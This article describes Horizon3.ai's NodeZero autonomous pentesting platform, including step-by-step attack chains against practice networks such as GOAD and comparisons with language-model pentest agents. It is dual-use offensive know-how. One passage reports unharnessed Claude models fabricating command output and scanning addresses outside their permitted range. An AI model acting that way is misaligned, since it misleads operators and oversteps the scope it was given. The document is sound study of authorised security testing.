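# NodeZero: Horizon3.ai's autonomous penetration testing platform

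## What NodeZero is, where it came from and who uses it

NodeZero is a commercial software service that attacks its customers' computer networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses and prove an intruder could use them before a real attacker does. This kind of authorised attack is called a penetration test, or pentest, and NodeZero automates the work, which security consultants have long done by hand. Horizon3.ai, a San Francisco company that now also goes by Horizon3, makes the service.

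### Penetration tests and vulnerability scans

A vulnerability scanner checks each machine on a network, compares its software and settings with a catalogue of known flaws, and lists the matches without exploiting them. On a large network the list can run to thousands of entries. Many are of no use to an attacker, because a firewall blocks access to the flawed program or the machine holds nothing of value.

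A penetration tester goes on to use the weakness. Code or a procedure that does this is called an exploit. When it works, the tester has proof of the problem and a new position to attack from. Suppose a neglected print server holds a file containing a password that also opens an administrator's account on a second machine. A scanner that grades each machine separately might rate both weaknesses as minor. Together they form an attack path, a sequence of steps in which each step makes the next possible. Lateral movement is the tester's term for going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network.

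Manual penetration testing takes time and skilled people, so most organisations buy it rarely. *The Future of Security*, Horizon3's statement of its strategy, cites the research firm Gartner as saying that many organisations test once a year or ad hoc because of the cost and a lack of in-house expertise. A Horizon3 executive told SiliconANGLE (2022) that for small and mid-sized firms "pentesting was just too expensive". Horizon3 also claims that a manual test typically covers less than one percent of a network. These claims all come through a company selling an alternative, and the one-percent figure in particular deserves some caution. But the basic complaint is hard to dispute, because networks change every week as people join, leave and install things, and a test done in spring reveals little about a server added in autumn.

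### Windows networks in brief

Much of an attack inside an office network involves Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users, computers and permissions of an organisation's Windows network. When an employee logs in, Active Directory checks the password and determines what that account may open. A domain is a group of users and computers that are administered together. A domain administrator controls practically everything in the domain, which is why Horizon3 lists that status first among NodeZero's objectives. A forest is a set of domains that trust one another, so an intruder who controls one domain may find a way into another. The practice network in Horizon3's GOAD run, a demonstration described in the next section, consists of such domains.

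Horizon3 offers NodeZero partly as a check on endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch individual computers and block or report suspicious activity. According to the company's factsheet *Cybersecurity From the Attacker’s Perspective* (2026), one feature tests whether a customer's EDR detects and stops real attack behaviour on the production network, the live network the organisation uses for its daily work.

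### A run as the customer sees it

An internal test assumes that the intruder already has a foothold. The customer first sets up a host, a computer or virtual machine from which NodeZero will work. Horizon3's *User Documentation* lists modest requirements of two processors and 8 GB of memory. The host goes in the part of the network where pentesting should start, according to *Host Requirements*, and the customer can remove it afterwards. For example, a host in the marketing department's segment tests what an attacker could reach from there.

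A cloud service named Core, which Horizon3 sets up afresh for each test, directs the attack. It sends instructions to the host, receives the results and selects the next action. In the manual, Horizon3 asks customers not to loosen their firewalls for the test, so that NodeZero meets the same obstacles as an attacker.

The customer next sets the scope, which is the set of addresses that NodeZero may attack. The current guide, *Run an Internal Pentest*, describes several ways to do this. The customer can list address ranges to include and exclude, or let NodeZero start with the block of some 65,000 possible addresses around its own host and spread into neighbouring blocks until it finds no more devices. The widest setting covers all of the nearly 18 million addresses that internet standards reserve for private networks. The customer can also supply information that an attacker could find, such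 as company names or words that employees are likely to use in passwords, and choose which kinds of attack to allow and how long the test should last.

Horizon3 promotes NodeZero as safe to run on production networks, but the guide describes exclusions as a way to protect sensitive systems and gives "production environments" as an example. In November 2026, a reviewer with manufacturing sites reported weekly tests at a new production facility without operational trouble, and praised the option to exclude fragile equipment. The review was written for G2, a software-ratings site, and also appears on Amazon's software marketplace.

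The customer then starts the test by running a single-use script on the host, and NodeZero runs without further direction. Staff can watch its progress live. They can also give it a working username and password partway through to see how far an attacker who had stolen them would get.

An external test needs no host, because NodeZero attacks from Horizon3's cloud, as an outsider on the internet would, but it requires more paperwork. The customer supplies the organisation's domain names and public addresses, and NodeZero searches public sources for related systems without exploiting any of them. The customer then reviews the results and authorises each system individually. Horizon3 flags systems that appear to be hosted by another company, which may not permit such attacks. Before launch, the customer must confirm that it has the legal authority to test everything on the list. By default,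 NodeZero drops any system whose address has changed since the search, which lowers the chance of attacking someone else who now has that address.

### Proof, repair and retest

After a test, the customer gets a ranked list of weaknesses. Each comes with evidence that the exploit worked, the steps in the attack path, the consequences and advice on how to fix it. Horizon3 emphasizes fixes that break many paths at once. The sample screen in *The NodeZero® Platform* suggests that correcting one insecure Java setting could remove 36% of the critical paths in that test. NodeZero also produces reports for executives and auditors.

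After the repair, the customer can run a smaller test against only the affected machines. SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026) describes this step as a rerun that confirms the path is closed, but according to Horizon3's own instructions, *Run 1-Click Verify*, a clean result means only that "NodeZero did not rediscover the weakness during this verification run". The quick retest covers only weaknesses that NodeZero can check reliably on one machine or a small group of them. Weaknesses that depend on a complex chain across several machines and accounts need another, broader test, and these are the findings that most distinguish a pentest from a scan.

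### What Horizon3 sells

Internal and external tests form the core of the product. Unlike these, the cloud tests start with privileged access granted by the customer. According to *Test Types*, NodeZero works through a privileged role in the customer's account in Amazon's cloud, and through an identity that the customer assigns to it in Microsoft's Azure. These tests are good at finding excessive permissions and exposed data, but less useful for showing how an outsider would get in. For Kubernetes, a system for running applications in containers across many machines, NodeZero runs inside the cluster itself.

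The Active Directory password audit looks for weak or compromised passwords and checks whether the organisation's password policy works. *Test Types* also lists tests of network segmentation (whether departments' networks are effectively separated), insider threats and phishing. The phishing test shows what an attacker could do with credentials that employees gave up in a phishing campaign. The newest addition is NodeZero WebApp, which tests custom web applications. Horizon3's July 2026 announcement, *Different Attack Surface. Same Outcome*, describes a tool that explores an application, logs in, attacks it and demonstrates the consequences.

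NodeZero also has a defensive feature called Tripwires. During each test, it leaves up to 100 decoys, such as fake files and credentials, along the attack paths it has found. Employees have no reason to touch them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and the security team gets an immediate alert, according to *NodeZero*, a 2024 factsheet on the UK government's supplier marketplace. Planting decoys is an old idea, but NodeZero uses the pentest to choose where to put them, placing them where an attack has just succeeded.

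AWS Marketplace's *Horizon3 NodeZero® Platform* gives list prices. The basic package costs $25,000 a year for 500 assets, which are the devices or hosts that NodeZero discovers and tests. A $32,500 package adds Tripwires and a service that warns of newly disclosed flaws and tests for them, and a $42,500 package also includes trend reporting. A one-time test of 1,000 assets costs $15,000, and the web application product costs $10,000. Large buyers can ask for a private quote, so these figures are at most a guide to what customers pay.

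The subscription differs economically from human testing because it puts no limit on the number of tests. A customer with 500 assets who tests every week pays roughly $480 per test. Horizon3 claims to offer the skills of a veteran tester "at a fraction of the cost and effort", but gives no figure. The manufacturing reviewer found that the company's asset count soon exceeded its licence, that the software on the hosts sometimes hung between tests and needed a reboot, and that the tests could set off the company's own security alarms. The reviewer also credited NodeZero with finding firewall management pages exposed to critical vulnerabilities, which led to an immediate upgrade.

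NodeZero averages 4.6 out of 5 across 84 ratings on AWS Marketplace, most of them from outside review sites. Customers can judge how convenient a tool is and whether its findings are real, but they seldom know what it missed, so the rating doesn't measure thoroughness.

### The company

Snehal Antani and Anthony Pillitiere founded Horizon3.ai in 2019. Antani, the chief executive, had been chief technology officer at Splunk, which makes software for collecting and searching computer logs. Pillitiere had been deputy chief technology officer at US Special Operations Command. Horizon3's company history gives no launch date for NodeZero. Antani said in August 2026 that the company had spent "six years" earning the right to test sensitive networks, which would put the start around 2020. An example in the user guide is dated September 2021.

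Investors have put in at least $420 million over four rounds. The law firm Fenwick represented the company in a $30 million Series B led by SignalFire and a $40 million Series C led by Craft Ventures. Built In's *Autonomous Security Company Horizon3.ai Raises $100M* (2025) reported that the venture firm NEA led a $100 million Series D in June 2025, which valued the company at $650 million. On 3 August 2026, Horizon3 (2026) announced the latest round, $250 million led by NEA and the security investor NightDragon at a valuation of more than $2 billion. Most of the new money will go into sales and marketing, including expansion into Singapore and Australia. Some will fund software agents that automatically repair what NodeZero finds.

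### Customers and resellers

The customer numbers come from Horizon3 itself and have risen quickly. In February 2025 the company announced in *The Market Shifts to Autonomous Pentesting* that over 3,000 customers had run 100,000 tests, and it still gave the figure of 3,000 organisations that June. By March 2026, 5,200 organisations had run 225,000 tests, according to TechIntelPro's *Horizon3.ai NodeZero Drives 102% ARR Growth with AI-Powered Pentesting*. On the same day in August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported more than 6,500 organisations and 300,000 tests, while Horizon3 reported over 7,000 and 310,000.

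What counts as a test matters more than the gap between the two August counts. A quick retest of one repaired machine appears in the customer's list as a separate pentest, just as a sweep of an entire company does, and it is unclear from the August announcement whether the total includes both. Even so, 310,000 tests across 7,000 organisations is about 44 each, far from the yearly testing Gartner described.

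Customers include multinational banks, healthcare networks and four of the ten largest companies on the Fortune list. US government customers include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, which uses NodeZero in a testing programme. According to Horizon3's *Press Releases*, internal tests became available in November 2026 to eligible Department of War customers in cloud environments at Impact Level 4, a security tier for sensitive but unclassified information.

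Horizon3.ai sells mostly through partners, which it says account for 90% of its business (Smith, 2026, *Horizon3 Invests $20M Into Partner Growth*). Many of these partners are managed security providers, which handle security for organisations too small to employ specialists. In March 2026, these providers served about 70% of NodeZero's customers. Horizon3.ai also reaches such providers in North America and Europe through Pax8, an online marketplace for IT service firms (*Horizon3.ai and Pax8 Expand Access to Offensive Security*).

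NCC Group, a British security consultancy, has used NodeZero since March 2025, both for autonomous tests and for hybrid tests that combine the tool with the work of NCC's human testers (NCC Group, 2025). Kevin Brown, the consultancy's chief operating officer, said the automation would leave consultants more time for advising clients, for research and for "challenging vulnerabilities". Horizon3 also has human testers, and the manufacturing reviewer had them carry out a manual pentest from the hosts already set up for NodeZero. Antani's phrase "no humans in the loop" therefore describes a single NodeZero run more accurately than it describes all the services customers buy with it.

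## How NodeZero finds weaknesses and joins them into an attack

To attack a network, NodeZero maps what it can reach and records each fact it confirms. It then chooses an action whose conditions those facts satisfy, runs it, adds the results to the record, and chooses again. Much of its power comes from adding the results, because a password gained on one machine can open a route that was previously closed.

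### The attack loop

NodeZero starts mapping by searching for live machines. It then checks which programs on each machine accept connections and infers what the machine is for. For example, a certain mix of login and directory services suggests a domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory for a domain.

*AI in Horizon3*, the company's overview of its technology, calls the result a "cyber terrain map" and refers to a graph of validated facts. NodeZero validates facts before relying on them. For example, a password in an old file may have expired, so NodeZero first tries to log in with it.

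NodeZero then repeatedly searches for the "next best action", based on the services it has found and on past success rates, according to Risky Business, a security news and podcast publisher. The actions are fixed code, and in most tests language models only support specific tasks.

### Attack graphs

Security researchers call the structure behind this method an attack graph. It maps attack steps, each of which requires certain conditions and yields new access. An arrow joins two steps when one yields what the other needs, so an attack path is a route along the arrows. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) traces this decades-old idea from the first academic models to BloodHound, a widely used tool that maps permissions in Active Directory.

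Take an invented company with a single domain. The attacker has a connection to the office network and no password. The company has three weaknesses, none of them alarming when viewed separately:

| Weakness | What the attacker needs first | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| The domain controller lists user names to anyone who asks | A network connection | The names of all staff accounts |
| A trainee chose a very common password | The trainee's account name | A working login as the trainee |
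| The trainee's account still has the right to reset passwords, left over from a helpdesk job | A login as the trainee | Control of a domain administrator's account |

At the start, the attacker can take only the first action. It provides the names needed for password guessing, and a correct guess provides the login needed for the reset. After three rounds, the attacker controls the domain. Fixing any one of the three weaknesses would have stopped this attack.

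Let F be the set of facts known so far, and suppose an action requires conditions C and produces results Y. The action is available when C ⊆ F, and if it succeeds, F becomes F ∪ Y. The program keeps trying available actions until F contains the goal, no untried action is available, or time runs out.

On an invented network modelled on a Windows practice lab, dos Santos found that three weaknesses rated medium became critical once the graph showed where they led. The graph also showed which steps to fix to break the chain most effectively. This was a single run on made-up data, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

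A real network usually offers many available actions at once, and the hard part is choosing among them. Horizon3.ai has not published its planning algorithm, so the example above shows the general method and may differ from NodeZero's own. One published rule comes from PentestGPT v2, an academic system that uses language models. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, score each branch of an attack as follows:

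score = φ + √2 · √(ln N / n) − 0.5 · δ

Here φ is the branch's estimated promise, N is the number of actions taken so far, n is the number spent on this branch, and δ is its estimated difficulty. The middle term grows for a branch while the system works on others, so the system eventually returns to it. After each action, φ moves 30% of the way towards 1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success or 0.1 for a failure. The system drops a branch that still looks very difficult after three attempts, but reconsiders it after finding a new password that might help.

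### Two practice machines

Hack The Box is a training site with deliberately vulnerable machines. In July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, NodeZero took over one called Active in three and a half minutes. Horizon3's timeline in *Hack The Box* (2021) shows that NodeZero found a shared folder open to anonymous visitors after 40 seconds, and got a service account's password from a settings file in that folder 11 seconds later. It used this ordinary login to request data encrypted with the administrator's password. It then guessed that password offline in almost two minutes and logged in as administrator.

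NodeZero found a second route through a critical flaw that became public only after the machine's release. The techniques were old and well known, and Horizon3 called them basic. But language models in 2021 could not run an attack like this, so conventional software must have chained the steps together.

The later run on a machine called Retro illustrates the loop better. *Hack The Box* (Horseman, 2025) describes how NodeZero entered as a guest with a blank password, collected user names and guessed one user's password. It reached the first target file in 11 minutes 47 seconds. It also found a misconfigured certificate service, which issues digital certificates that can be used in place of a password. The service would issue a certificate in an administrator's name, but only to members of certain groups, and the user whose password NodeZero had guessed belonged to none of them.

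NodeZero set that path aside. Meanwhile, it took over a computer account with a guessable password through another line of attack. Computer accounts belong by default to one of the required groups, so NodeZero returned to the certificate service, got its certificate and took control of the domain. This can be described simply as one action supplying a condition that another action needed, though Horseman sees "true autonomous intelligence" in it.

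### Five hosts in 14 minutes

The fullest public example is an August 2025 run against Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a deliberately vulnerable practice network built by the security company Orange Cyberdefense. GOAD has five Windows hosts in three domains and two forests. *How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025) explains how Horizon3 made it harder than the standard version. Every host had the latest patches, which ruled out the well-known exploits that can take over a server in one step. Some older network protocols that attackers often abuse were unavailable. Horizon3 also turned on Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in security software, on the one host where GOAD leaves it off.

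GOAD's setup guide made the attack easier by telling users to restart one of the domain controllers. GOAD's designers meant this server to allow anonymous access, but it doesn't do so until it has been restarted. NodeZero got in through this weakness. Without the restart, it would have had to begin the attack some other way.

Sunkavally's *NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (2025) describes a run in which NodeZero received a range of addresses to attack, with no login, hints or human help. It spent the first few minutes mapping the network and tried the usual quick attacks, which failed. Then it connected anonymously to the domain controller for NORTH, one of the domains, and downloaded the list of users. One account's description field contained the user's password. NodeZero logged in with it and started two attacks in parallel.

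The first attack targeted NORTH and its parent domain, SEVENKINGDOMS. Some attempts failed, but a script in a shared folder contained a second user's password, and that user had administrator rights on a server. NodeZero used the exposed password and the excessive rights to compromise its first host 5 minutes and 37 seconds after the start, which also gave it any credentials stored there.

These included a third user's password hash. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and Windows will sometimes accept it in place of the password. This user was also an administrator on NORTH's domain controller, so NodeZero used the hash to log in there and took control of its first domain at 8:17. That gave it the secret key that NORTH uses to sign login tickets. As Sunkavally points out, the security boundary is the forest, not the domain, so NodeZero could use the key to forge a ticket with administrator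 rights over the whole forest. It used the ticket to take over SEVENKINGDOMS at 9:21.

The second attack took longer. ESSOS, the third domain, belongs to a separate forest but accepts users from NORTH. NodeZero used its original login to list the ESSOS accounts and found one with a login safeguard turned off. This let it collect a hash of the account's password, which Horizon3's computers cracked in a couple of minutes, giving NodeZero an ordinary login inside ESSOS. A misconfigured certificate service then issued it a certificate in the name of a domain administrator, much as on Retro, giving it control of ESSOS at 13:45. At 14:25 NodeZero used the administrator's credentials to enter the last host.

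That is how long it took to control every host. A full test takes longer, and the setup guide recommends allowing at least two hours so slower attacks, such as password guessing, have time to run. The full report also contains many attack paths that weren't needed to take control of the hosts.

### How much faster than a person?

Horizon3's press release, *Horizon3.ai’s NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory*, says a human expert would take 12 to 16 hours and that NodeZero is 50 times faster. The campaign page *NodeZero Solves GOAD* repeats both figures. Horizon3 used the low end of its range, since 12 hours is about 50 times NodeZero's time of 14 minutes 25 seconds, while 16 hours is about 67 times.

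The human figure is weak because neither document gives a source for it. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) estimates that the work would take a junior tester 8 to 16 hours, which would make NodeZero 33 to 67 times faster. But this is also a rough guess, and it covers a broader search for weaknesses, while NodeZero's 14 minutes cover only the single winning route to each host. NodeZero is clearly much faster than a person, but nobody has shown how many times faster.

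GOAD is also an easier target than most companies in several ways. Its makers publish diagrams of its weaknesses, and other people have written complete walkthroughs. NodeZero's engineers could have practised on it, and Horizon3 doesn't rule this out in its accounts. But the weaknesses are common, and Sunkavally reports seeing the same kinds in customers' networks all the time.

An attacker can also map GOAD's five hosts in minutes, while a real company may have thousands, most of them of no use to them. Deng and colleagues call GOAD the closest current benchmark to a realistic company network, but warn that real systems may have no exploitable weakness at all, whereas GOAD always contains an attack path. Finally, Defender was running, but no security team was there to read an alert, disconnect a server or change a stolen password. Later tests with Defender, described below, partly address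 this.

### Language models on the same network

In the press release announcing its result, Horizon3 argued that language models fail at attacks across many hosts. There was good evidence for this at the time. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) had described the first system in which language models attacked GOAD with no human help. The system started with a list of possible user names and took over individual accounts. Because GOAD is public, Happe and Cito also checked whether the models were using memorised passwords to skip steps, and found no cases.

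A year later, PentestGPT v2 compromised four of the five hosts in all three of its trials, while the general-purpose systems it was compared with compromised two at most. A typical run took 186 minutes and cost $28.50. Deng and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time to see which ones helped. With better attack tools, the count on GOAD stayed at two hosts. Adding the planning method raised it to three, and adding a memory that stored passwords and other findings outside the model raised it to four. This supports the idea behind NodeZero's design, that a long attack depends on keeping a reliable record and choosing well from it.

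By October 2026 language models could take all three domains, according to a study that tested nine of them inside NeuroSploit, a harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and limits). The fastest model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 118 minutes and the slowest, Claude Opus 4.6, needed 182. NodeZero took the third domain in under 14 minutes, roughly 9 to 13 times faster. It also had a harder start, because it had to find a fictional user's password for itself, while NeuroSploit began with a working login for the same user.

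Still, the two runs had different aims. NeuroSploit tried to demonstrate 14 kinds of attack, and it had a second model check each finding, which takes time. dos Santos also ran three Claude models without the harness, giving them the same login and attack tools:

| Model | Kinds of attack shown, with harness | Without harness | Time to three domains, with harness | Without harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
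| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 54% | 134 min | Over 400 min |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 39% | 152 min | Over 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 21% | 182 min | Did not finish in 8 hours |

Without the harness, the models sometimes made up command output or assumed a password worked because it looked right. NodeZero tests each password, which guards against the second mistake. Opus 4.8 without the harness also guessed passwords often enough to lock users out of a real network, and it scanned addresses outside its permitted range.

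The study has weak points. Its author also created NeuroSploit, and the paper lists three runs per unassisted model in one place and nine in another. The large gap between the two conditions is more convincing than any exact percentage. Horizon3's argument was reasonable in August 2025 but is now out of date, because language models can complete GOAD, though NodeZero is still much faster.

### New exploits

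The attack loop can only use the actions it has. Horizon3's attack team supplies exploits for newly discovered flaws, including some that have no patch yet, according to the *Ampito x Horizon3.ai NodeZero Factsheet*. Each new exploit adds a step to the attack graph, with its own conditions and results. The loop can in principle use that step in any attack where the conditions hold, without anyone scripting the whole path. The company tests every action internally before using it on customers, according to *AI in Horizon3*.

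Under this arrangement, NodeZero can miss a flaw for which it has no action, even one that might be obvious to a human tester. GOAD's weaknesses are well known, so results on it are little help in estimating how often this happens.

### Safety on production networks

NodeZero uses many of the same techniques as a real attack, which can lock people out of their accounts or crash a server. Horizon3's main protection is a set of switches, which *Attack Configuration* lists with a risk level of none, low, moderate or high for each. For example, by default NodeZero guesses a password for each Active Directory user only twice an hour, and it stops guessing in a domain once it detects three locked-out users. Horizon3 still warns of at least a small risk of locking out legitimate users.

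The two exploits rated high target old Windows flaws. One may crash the machine, and Horizon3 advises against using it on production systems. The other is very likely to crash the file-sharing service. Another exploit can restart certain older routers, and a check for open printers may make some models print pages.

The ratings measure disruption, so they can understate other problems. Several options rated "none" change accounts or permissions and then try to undo the change. If the clean-up fails, one can leave an account with elevated privileges, and another can leave an administrator account that staff have to remove by hand. An intruder could use either account, even if neither interrupts anyone's work. Until 27 August 2026, customers also couldn't stop NodeZero from trying out any keys to Amazon's cloud that it found during a test, an action now rated moderate.

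If a customer disables every optional attack, NodeZero still runs most of the exploits that Horizon3 considers harmless, but it skips Active Directory attacks, password cracking and the extraction of stored credentials. The GOAD demonstration relied on all three, so the customer gets a much shallower test than the one shown there.

When NodeZero tests a web application, a model rates the risk of each proposed action, and fixed code enforces the decision. *Safety and Impact* warns that "production-safe does not mean that testing makes no changes", since a test may create accounts or leave test data behind. Horizon3 recommends starting with a non-production copy of the application where possible.

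Public reports of failures are few and fairly mild. In a review on AWS's marketplace, a customer of four years said that large NodeZero tests sometimes stalled or needed intervention in the early days, but could not remember the last time that happened. The customer added that in production "we might still try to avoid unnecessary risk."

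## What NodeZero leaves to language models, and how its rivals differ

NodeZero's network tests use language models for advice, while conventional software plans and carries out the attack. The newer web application tests also use language models to help design the attacks. Horizon3's main promise about AI, that it never writes or runs exploits, fits the network tests but not the web application tests.

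### Who does what in a network test

Horizon3 divides the work among four kinds of software, according to *AI in Horizon3*. Graph reasoning plans the attack. Classical machine learning, meaning smaller statistical models trained for one narrow task, picks out files that look worth reading. Fixed code, already tested by Horizon3, carries out the exploits. Language models handle tasks that require understanding text.

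For one of these jobs, a model looks at job roles, access rights and naming patterns, and tags some compromised users and machines as high-value. A payroll manager's account, for instance, might be worth more to a thief than its modest permissions suggest. NodeZero then tests the tagged targets more deeply and raises their risk scores. Models also read the files that the classifier has selected, looking for passwords, personal data, financial records and intellectual property. Horizon3 announced both features in November 2025, three months after the GOAD run.

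When a run stalls, a model suggests what to try next. Models also write summaries for executives and answer staff questions during a test. Horizon3 picks an existing model for each task, such as Claude, Llama or Mistral, rather than training its own general-purpose models, and builds the prompts from facts NodeZero has validated. Because the models read stolen files, it matters where they run. Horizon3 runs them on its own infrastructure or on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and says in *Safety and Impact* that it sends no raw customer data to outside model providers.

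Horizon3.ai promises that "NodeZero never uses GenAI to create or execute exploits," but the models can still change the course of an attack. A password that a model finds in a file may open a route to another machine, and a high-value tag changes where NodeZero spends its time. False alarms should do little harm, since NodeZero tries a password before relying on it. Missing a password is worse, because NodeZero may never find the path it opens, and the customer has no way of knowing.

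### A mistaken citation

Because of this division of labour, NodeZero is poor evidence about whether language models can chain exploits. In *Thinking in Graphs* (October 2026), dos Santos proposes ChainGraph, which gives a language model agent an attack graph as external memory. Dos Santos argues that commercial products are the strongest proof that such agents already chain exploits, and gives NodeZero as one of two examples, saying that its makers built a harness "around the model".

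Horizon3 describes nearly the reverse, a graph planner with language models attached. dos Santos relies on an academic evaluation that ran NodeZero on GOAD as a black box. Such a test can show that NodeZero chains exploits, but not which component does the chaining. NodeZero's 2021 run on Hack The Box also points to conventional software. The error barely affects dos Santos's conclusion, though, since language models did complete GOAD in the NeuroSploit tests.

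### Web application tests

A library of prepared exploits suits office networks because thousands of organisations run the same Windows software. A company's own ordering site, however, is unique, and its worst flaw may be a mistake in its rules that lets a customer see someone else's order by changing the order number in a request. Testers call this broken access control, and finding it requires some idea of what each user should be able to see.

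Horizon3 therefore gives language models more to do in the web application test, which it added to NodeZero as a separate test type in August 2026, according to its release notes, *2026.08* (2026). AI agents explore the application, log in and keep the session alive. Every test also uses what Horizon3 calls Extended Agents, which use the application's responses to decide where to look next and design follow-up requests to match. Horizon3 warns in *Safety and Impact* that "results can vary between runs".

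This seems to conflict with the promise about exploits. A request that fetches another customer's order is an exploit in the ordinary sense, so if an AI agent designs that request, generative AI has created an exploit. Horizon3 could answer that "exploit" means only prepared attack code, or that fixed code ultimately controls what runs. But the company also says that every action is deterministic and tested internally, and nobody can test a request in advance if an agent designs it during the run. The promise still matches Horizon3's description of its network tests, but it is out of date for web applications.

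### A model's guess and a tool's check

NodeZero keeps the older division of labour for some web application attacks. Goyette (2026), in *AI Has Ideas. sqlmap Has Receipts*, describes how NodeZero looks for SQL injection. In this attack, the attacker supplies text that the application mistakenly treats as part of a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. This can expose or change the data.

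NodeZero first crawls the application and lists every place where a user can supply input. A language model judges whether each input could plausibly end up in a database query. If so, NodeZero passes it to sqlmap, a specialised testing tool that is nearly 20 years old. If sqlmap finds signs of injection, NodeZero runs a more thorough scan to confirm the flaw.

Goyette's example involves headers, extra fields in a web request that users don't normally see. Testing every header on every request would be slow and noisy. But suppose one page uses an unusual header that a fixed list of common headers would not include, and its name suggests that it holds a customer number. The application probably looks that number up in a database, so the model marks the header for testing. A human tester would draw the same inference from the name.

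Checking with sqlmap removes false alarms, but sqlmap never tests an input that the model wrongly skipped. Goyette says NodeZero tests any input with a reasonable chance of reaching a query, which lowers that risk but takes more time. SQL injection also suits this approach because a trusted tool exists to confirm it. No such tool exists for checking whether a supervisor is supposed to see another department's timesheets.

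The published error rates combine all kinds of web weakness. The product page, Horizon3's *NodeZero WebApp*, gives a false positive rate under 10% across about 380 vulnerabilities. The July factsheet of the same name, Horizon3's *NodeZero WebApp* (2026), gives under 8% across more than 500. Even the lower rate allows about 40 false findings in 500, so "proof" slightly overstates what the customer receives. A false positive rate also does not measure missed flaws. The best evidence on missed flaws is an anecdote from the 95-customer early-access programme. Horizon3 (2026) reports that NodeZero found a broken access control flaw at a major social media company that human reviewers had missed.

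### Is "autonomous" the right word?

Horizon3 calls NodeZero autonomous, as most of its rivals call their own products. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argues that the industry uses the word too freely. Automation follows rules that people set in advance, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system adapts to situations that its designers never explicitly programmed. Customers who confuse the two may cut human oversight just when they need it. Mayoral-Vilches proposes six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

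| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No tools | Nothing | Everything |
| 1. Manual tools | Runs specific tasks on command | Make every decision |
| 2. Language model assistance | Suggests a plan | Carry out and supervise each action |
| 3. Semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined situations | Handle unusual cases, check findings and plan repairs |
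| 4. Cybersecurity AI | Covers the whole assessment, including repairs or advice on them | Oversee the work |
| 5. Autonomous | Everything, in all conditions | Nothing (no such system exists) |

Mayoral-Vilches has a stake in this because he helped build CAI, a competing open-source system that the paper uses as its example of Level 4. The paper mentions Horizon3.ai only for its fundraising and doesn't rate NodeZero.

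In internal tests, NodeZero plans, scans and exploits without help, so it reaches at least Level 3. It also suggests repairs, as Mayoral-Vilches credits CAI with doing, so by the same standard it belongs at Level 4. If Level 4 requires the software to make the repairs itself, NodeZero falls short, though it can pass its findings to other programs that make them. External tests rank lower because they pause for the customer to authorise each system. Under a stricter rule in the same paper, a system that needs a human click partway through can reach Level 3 at most.

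The levels are mostly based on counting tasks, but Mayoral-Vilches defines autonomy by adaptation. NodeZero's network attacks only partly meet that definition. NodeZero builds attack paths that nobody scripted, as it did on the Retro machine, but people wrote every step in advance. Similarly, a chess program uses the legal moves its programmers supply to play games they never imagined. But nobody has a complete list of ways into a network, as they do for chess moves, and NodeZero's planner can't invent a missing action.

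Horizon3 could reply that a run needs no human, whatever people wrote beforehand. Human testers also use exploits that other people wrote, and this doesn't make them automated. Mayoral-Vilches objects that a human developer "designs the brain" of these systems, but that is true of all software and would rule out Level 5 by definition. The reply accurately describes a single internal run, but it doesn't show that NodeZero can handle unfamiliar situations, which is what a customer needs to know before dismissing its human testers.

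More autonomy in this sense isn't always better for the customer. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that unpredictable actions make it harder to review an agent's safety beforehand or explain an incident afterwards. The Extended Agents are the most autonomous part of NodeZero by Mayoral-Vilches's definition, and also the part Horizon3 can least predict.

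### The competition

Few of NodeZero's rivals do exactly the same job. XBOW, Pentera and Novee are security companies that sell AI-driven pentests, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is a language model that needs a harness and a skilled user.

| Product | What it attacks | What chooses the next step | How it proves a finding | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NodeZero network tests | Company networks and cloud accounts | Graph planner, with advice from language models | A completed exploit | Customer sets the scope and authorises external systems |
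| NodeZero WebApp | Custom web applications | Fixed methods and AI agents | Request logs and screenshots, plus sqlmap for SQL injection | Customer sets the scope and reviews skipped pages |
| XBOW | Web applications | AI agents | Separate validation programs | Staff reviewed its HackerOne reports |
| Pentera Apps | Web applications | An AI model, within fixed limits | An exploit script that developers can replay | Customer can pause or stop any test |
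| Novee Infrastructure Pentesting | Internal networks | An AI agent | Evidence and steps to reproduce it | Customer sets limits and names key assets |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Software such as browsers and operating systems | The model, under a researcher's direction | A working exploit | OpenAI approves users, who set the scope |

XBOW became known through HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws in their systems. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company started with existing hacking challenges, built its own benchmark and then, in June 2025, took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. That August, XBOW (2025) announced that it had reached first place globally. A post on the forum LessWrong, *milestone announcements by young ai applications startups*, notes that XBOW led in reputation and never claimed to lead in earnings. The ranking therefore doesn't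 show that XBOW found the most valuable flaws.

XBOW did not work entirely alone either. According to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*, its head of security said that the findings were "fully automated", but staff reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy. Mayoral-Vilches treats this as proof of a human in the loop. How much the review mattered depends on how many of the roughly 1,000 reports the staff corrected or held back.

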